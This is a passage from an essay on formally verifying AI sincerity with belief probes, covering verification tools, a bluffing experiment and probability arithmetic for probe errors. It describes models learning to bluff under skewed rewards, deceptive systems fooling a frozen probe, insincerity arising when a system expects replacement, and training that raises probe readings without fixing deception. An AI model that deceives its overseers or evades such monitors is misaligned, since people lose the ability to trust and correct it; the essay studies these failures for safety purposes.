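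A more direct test would use cases where the tool contradicts the kind of label it was calibrated on. Suppose researchers calibrate a probe on a route planner's plain answers. In 100 later cases, the planner says that a bridge is safe, but the probe indicates that the planner doesn't believe this. Judged by the planner's answers, the probe is wrong every time. The researchers leave the probe unchanged and predict in advance that the planner will avoid these bridges when it has to deliver something on time and nobody has asked about them. If it avoids 90 of the 100, but normally uses bridges that it calls safe when the probe agrees, then the probe has detected something that the planner's answers didn't show.

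The 100 cases would have to include safe bridges that the planner wrongly believes are dangerous, because otherwise a tool that detected only whether bridges are safe could do as well. They should also include beliefs that the planner acquired in ways the probe's makers had never used, and lies that nobody had instructed it to tell. A separate team should run the delivery test without seeing the probe's readings. If the probe kept predicting the planner's choices better than the planner's own statements did, and better than a classifier given only the text, researchers would have a reason to trust the reading over the label, much as people came to trust the thermoscope over their hands.

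## What a proof establishes when its terms come from a learned tool

Suppose a belief probe has passed every test researchers could devise. An engineer can then replace "Believes(p)" in a specification with the probe's reading and try to prove that the system meets the specification.

### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove statements of the form

*for every input x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))*

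Here f is the function the network computes, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

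A very small network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs and computes

*y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂*

An engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. The verifier searches for a counterexample, a pair of inputs in that range with y above 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first term is 0, so y = x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ > x₂, then y = x₁, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the statement is true for every input pair in the range. There are infinitely many such pairs, and nobody ran the network on any of them. Each such unit can double the number of cases, and larger networks have thousands of units.

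P and Q have to be formulas, which limits what engineers can specify. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Engineers therefore mostly verify properties such as robustness, which means that a small change to the picture doesn't change the answer. "Believes" is as hard to write as a formula as "dog", and people also don't agree on which systems believe something, whereas they can agree on which pictures show dogs.

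Most verifiers accept requirements in a common query language, VNN-LIB. In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues listed among its defects that it could not express properties of hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and its output. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, removed that limit by letting engineers name the output of any internal step of the network and state conditions on it. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give a formal account in which a query is a list of conditions and the solver determines whether any input satisfies all of them. To prove a requirement, the engineer enters the conditions for breaking it, and a verdict of "unsatisfiable" means that no input meets those conditions.

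The conditions can contain sums, products and comparisons, which is all that a linear probe needs. Take the three-activation probe from the earlier example, and suppose it reads whether a network believes that a bridge is safe. The network gives one score to "safe" and another to "unsafe" and announces whichever is higher. The query would contain three conditions:

- The input is in the chosen range.
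- The score for "safe" is higher than the score for "unsafe".
- The probe's reading is below its threshold, which means that 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ < 0.5.

If no input satisfies all three, the network never classifies the bridge as safe while the probe's reading is below its threshold. But the standard connects h₁, h₂ and h₃ to the network only through the name of a step in the model file, and nothing in the query connects them to belief.

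### What engineers can verify about language models

A language model is harder to verify than a network that gives one fixed answer to each input. The language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to calculated probabilities, then takes that token as part of its next input. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note that existing verifiers can't handle this combination. Their verifier, BEAVER, computes guaranteed limits on the probability that the model's response to a single prompt is acceptable.

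Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with a total probability of 0.25, and has not yet explored the remaining 0.15. The true probability that the model gives an acceptable response is between 0.60 and 0.75. BEAVER repeatedly picks the most likely unresolved text, extends it if it is unfinished and checks it if it is complete. The bounds on the probability get closer together as it works, and they are valid whenever it stops.

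Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt safe if BEAVER proved that the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable response, and risky if it proved that the chance was lower. When Llama-3.3-70B completed computer code, 155 prompts were risky because of insecure completions, 25 were safe and 120 remained undecided. Code and toxicity prompts took about two minutes each for responses of at most 32 tokens, and longer responses require more computation. A related method by Nazeri and colleagues (2026) gives only a lower limit on the probability of harmful content, so it can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

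BEAVER's toxicity guarantees depend on a trained classifier, Detoxify. BEAVER judges each complete response with an "oracle", which can be any function that always gives the same verdict on the same response. For toxicity, the oracle checks whether Detoxify's score is below 0.5. The result is therefore a proven bound on how often that happens, and Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the oracle.

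The oracle receives only the response, whereas a belief probe needs activations. An engineer could probably solve this by having the oracle rerun the model on the response and apply the probe, since the prompt, weights and response text together determine the activations. BEAVER would then bound the probability that the model asserts something with a low probe reading, but only for one prompt and a short answer, which is much weaker than showing that a requirement "always" holds.

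### Two languages that admit learned terms

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed putting learned terms into the specification itself. Their language is called NESAL, and their main example is a self-driving car that must slow down at stop signs. Nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, so the engineer trains a second network, g, to recognise them. The requirement for the driving network, f, becomes

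*{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}*

The first bracket is the condition that both networks receive the same image, the middle part runs them, and the last bracket is the condition their outputs must meet. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. They advise training it on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't share systematic errors. If neither network recognised a stop sign half covered in snow, f could fail to stop the car and still satisfy the requirement.

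They tested the idea on very small networks. One requirement was that whenever g assigns an image to a certain class, f does too. For traffic signs, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, their verifier proved this for every network they trained. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which exceeded the time limit. The proofs cover every possible image of that size, but the requirement would also be true if g never reported the sign, so an engineer has to check separately that g does report it.

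NESAL needed a modified verifier because the standard tools accepted only one network at a time. CAISAR, a fuller specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, also handles several networks. VNN-LIB, the common standard, has done so since version 2.0, so an engineer can now use it to write the stop-sign requirement.

Con-spec, a language from Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, comes closer to what the sincerity requirement needs. It has terms for concepts, such as "wheels" and "ears", and compares how strongly they are present. A typical requirement is

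*predict(truck) implies wheels > ears*

so that a network which calls an image a truck should find more evidence of wheels in it than of ears. The formula has no truth value until someone supplies a representation map, *rep*, which assigns each concept a function from images to numbers. Mangal and colleagues define satisfaction relative to this map and to a set of inputs B:

*(f, rep, B) ⊨ e when e is true of f, x and rep for every x in B*

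Mangal and colleagues built *rep* with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can score how well a text fits a picture. To apply *rep* to the image classifier ResNet18, they learned a further map from ResNet18's activations to CLIP's. On test images of trucks, comparisons such as "wheels > wings" mostly came out as people would expect. The researchers take this as evidence that *rep* is meaningful, and state that their verification is "sound only with respect to" it.

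In one image used by Mangal and colleagues, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly, but the reading they computed from ResNet18's activations indicated a ship. They count this as the map failing to reproduce CLIP's representation. For anyone who wants to read a network's beliefs, this is slightly encouraging, because the reading matched the network's own mistake.

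The proofs were much weaker than the tests. Mangal and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each of 512 activations over the images that ResNet18 classified as trucks, and took B to be every combination of values within those ranges. They then tried narrower ranges, based on correctly classified images or on groups of images that activated the network in similar ways. Violations became smaller as the ranges narrowed, but the requirements held only in small regions. Three regions had no violations of any requirement, but each contained a single input, so the proof established no more than a test would have.

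### The sincerity requirement with a probe in it

In Con-spec's style, the sincerity requirement would be

*(f, rep, B) ⊨ Asserts(p) implies rep(p) ≥ t*

with *rep(p)* as the probe's reading for p. If a verifier proves this, the engineer knows that for every input in B, whenever the system asserts p, the probe reads at least t. Belief enters only through a second premise:

1. Proved: for every input in B, if the system asserts p, the reading for p is at least t.
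2. Assumed: for every input in B, if the reading for p is at least t, the system believes p.
3. Therefore, for every input in B, if the system asserts p, it believes p.

The second line states only half of the linking assumption, that a high reading guarantees belief, because the sincerity proof requires only that half. A ban on intended deception requires the other half. An engineer would prove that the reading for such an intention is always low, and would have to assume that the intention never occurs without a high reading. A probe that misses half of all intentions could therefore be useless for that proof, while a belief probe that often reads low when the system does believe p only makes the sincerity proof harder to obtain.

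Without the second premise, the first can establish almost nothing. If the probe gave a high reading for every statement, the verifier would prove the requirement for any system, including one that lied constantly. A proof about the lamp at Three Mile Island would have had the same weakness if it covered the magnet's current but not the valve's position.

### How much a pass is worth

The linking assumption is unlikely to be perfectly true, so an engineer needs to know how much a pass establishes when the probe sometimes errs. This depends on how the team uses the probe. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

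Suppose first that the probe filters the system's assertions as it runs, checking each one and blocking those with low readings. Suppose also that one assertion in a thousand is insincere, and that the filter passes 98% of sincere assertions and 5% of insincere ones.

| Out of 1,000,000 assertions | Sincere | Insincere |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| The filter passes, if it lets through 5% of insincere ones | 979,020 | 50 |
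| The filter passes, if it lets through 50% of insincere ones | 979,020 | 500 |

With the better filter, 50 of the 979,070 assertions that users see are insincere, or about 1 in 19,600. With the worse filter, the rate is about 1 in 1,960, which is still an improvement on 1 in 1,000. The filter also blocks 19,980 sincere assertions, so even with the better version, only about 1 in 22 blocked assertions is insincere. A developer might accept that, since an imperfect filter still blocks some insincere assertions every day it runs.

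A proof over all inputs differs because it produces one result for the whole system. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is insincere somewhere in B. Suppose also that a sincere system has a 90% chance of passing and an insincere one has a 5% chance. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are sincere and 720 of those pass, while 200 are insincere and 10 pass. So if the system passes, the chance that it is insincere falls to 10 in 730, or about 1.4%.

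Now suppose that an insincere system also has a 90% chance of passing. Then 180 of the 200 insincere systems pass, which is 20% of the 900 that pass in total. The engineer started at 20%, so the proof has not changed the probability that a system is insincere, even though the theorem is still true and the verifier has made no mistake.

The 5% for systems can't be taken from the 5% for single assertions, because they are different quantities. An insincere system passes the proof only if the probe reads high on every insincere assertion it makes in B. If there were a hundred of these and the probe's errors were unrelated, its chance of passing would be practically zero, and the proof would be far stronger than the filter. But the errors probably have a common cause. If training has produced a kind of lie that the probe can't detect, all hundred will pass. This is a serious possibility, since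 Cooney and colleagues' probes did little better than guessing on some models trained to lie.

The 90% for sincere systems is also generous. The proof fails if the probe gives a low reading on even one input in B. If its errors were independent, a probe that passes 98% of sincere assertions would pass a hundred in a row only 13% of the time, and B normally contains many more than a hundred inputs. This may be partly why Mangal and colleagues could prove so little with a map that did well on test images.

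### Inputs on which nobody tested the probe

Researchers evaluate a probe on a sample, perhaps ten thousand statements in ordinary prose. A theorem about "all inputs" also covers gibberish, which makes up almost all of the 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the conclusion is to be about belief on all inputs, the linking assumption must hold for gibberish too, and nobody has any evidence about what the probe's reading means there.

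Even an honest system can fail verification because of strange inputs. A verifier searches for any input that breaks the requirement, and it will often find one that no user would type. When Xie and colleagues verified a requirement on how confidently a network classifies digits, the counterexamples looked like random noise. Mangal and colleagues concluded for this reason that it was too strict to require a property to hold for all inputs.

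Engineers want B to contain exactly the inputs that the system will meet. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this set usually has no exact definition, so engineers often approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Xie and colleagues used another learned tool, an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress and rebuild its input. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they required the property only for images that it rebuilt accurately. The counterexamples then looked like digits.

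This is a sensible repair, but it adds a second linking assumption, that the autoencoder rebuilds an input well exactly when the input is normal. The repair could also exclude the inputs that matter most. A system might be insincere only in rare situations, such as when it learns that its developers plan to replace it. If the autoencoder had been trained on few texts of that kind, the requirement would not apply to them.

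### Retraining can shift a reading

Developers keep training their systems, and a proof about one set of weights does not cover the weights that later training produces. Developers can rerun the verifier on the new weights, but the greater danger is that the same probe no longer measures what it did on the old ones.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured this in a small language model with about 3 billion parameters. The model received facts and rules and had to decide whether a conclusion followed from them. In further training, it earned a fixed reward for answering that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. It earned a reward for answering that the conclusion did not follow only if it also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. When the fixed reward was high enough relative to the other, the model began to answer that every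 conclusion followed.

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe that could tell from the activations, with 99% accuracy, whether the conclusion followed. They kept that probe frozen and applied it to the trained models, then fitted a new probe to each trained model for comparison. These are the results for the task with two-level proofs:

| | Ten runs that ended in bluffing | Runs that ended honest |
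|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe with its original cutoff, accuracy | 50.8–72.5% | 91–99.6% |
| Frozen probe, how well it ranks cases (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Refitted probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5–99.6% |

The bluffing models' activations still contained the information, and the frozen probe still ranked most cases correctly, but its scores had shifted. The probe was supposed to give a positive score when the conclusion followed and a negative score when it did not. In the honest models, the average score for conclusions that did not follow was between −18 and −9. In the bluffing models, it was between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for conclusions that did follow.

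After the shift, the frozen probe gave a positive score to between 55% and 98% of the conclusions that did not follow, depending on the run, and the model asserted nearly all of these. A check that used the frozen probe would therefore have passed most of the bluffs as sincere, which is the error the sincerity requirement most needs to avoid. The probe played no part in the reward, so the model had not been trained to fool it.

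The probe may have been tracking a mixture of the right answer and the answer the model was about to give. These nearly always matched before the training, but when the model began to bluff, only the answer it gave changed. Another possible explanation is that the model partly came to believe that the conclusions followed, although the success of the refitted probes is evidence against this.

Refitting solved the problem here because a computer program could label every case, but nobody has such labels for most of the beliefs that matter in a real system. A developer could at least check how far the readings have moved, since VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query refer to two versions of a network with the same structure and different weights. But a large shift would show only that the linking assumption needs testing again, and unchanged readings would not prove that they still indicated belief.

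Training a system on the verifier's counterexamples until a failed proof succeeds creates a further risk. The training might stop the system from asserting what it doesn't believe, or it might raise the probe's reading but leave the system insincere. The verifier would accept either result. In the earlier calculation, such training moves an insincere system's chance of passing from 5% towards 90%.

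### Whether the conditional proof is worth having

The best defence of such proofs is that every proof about the world is conditional. The proof for the zoo's turnstile assumed that the damper spaces out the pushes. A good proof puts everything uncertain into a few stated assumptions, so that people know what to investigate. Wadhwa and colleagues add that benchmarks use the same oracles as their verifier, so an unreliable oracle would undermine ordinary testing as well. Similarly, a team that tests sincerity by taking probe readings on a sample of assertions also needs the linking assumption, and it learns about fewer inputs than a proof would cover.

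The comparison with the turnstile has some merit, but it makes the probe seem better supported than it is. An engineer can time the damper with a stopwatch, and physics gives some reason to expect the same result tomorrow. The assumption linking the probe's output to the system's beliefs is about as hard to establish as the sincerity requirement itself, because testing it requires cases where researchers already know what the system believes, and in those cases they could check its sincerity directly.

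The proof therefore adds something only if the link between the probe's reading and the system's belief carries over to new cases more dependably than sincerity does. It could well do so, because a system's sincerity may depend on what it stands to gain, while the way it represents what it takes to be true might be much the same everywhere. Researchers could then establish the link on routine questions about cities and medicines, and the proof would extend the result to questions where the system has a reason to mislead. Bottman and Oblomkov's results count against relying on this, because the probe's cutoff failed only in the models that had learned to bluff, but they don't rule it out, because its ranking still held.

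Failed proofs may be more useful than successful ones for now. Each counterexample is an input on which the system asserts p while the probe reads low, so either the assertion is insincere or the probe is wrong. Researchers can then investigate which is true in that case, for instance by checking whether the system acts on p.

Even after a successful proof, the label "verified sincere" would mislead anyone who didn't know about the second premise. VNN-LIB 2.0 offers a modest precedent for declaring such assumptions. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a proof can fail for the network as it actually runs. Roy and colleagues therefore require engineers who accept this risk to declare it in the query by giving the numbers the type "real". A certificate of sincerity could similarly name the weights, the probe, the threshold and the set B,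 and state the linking assumption next to the theorem, along with the cases on which it was last tested.
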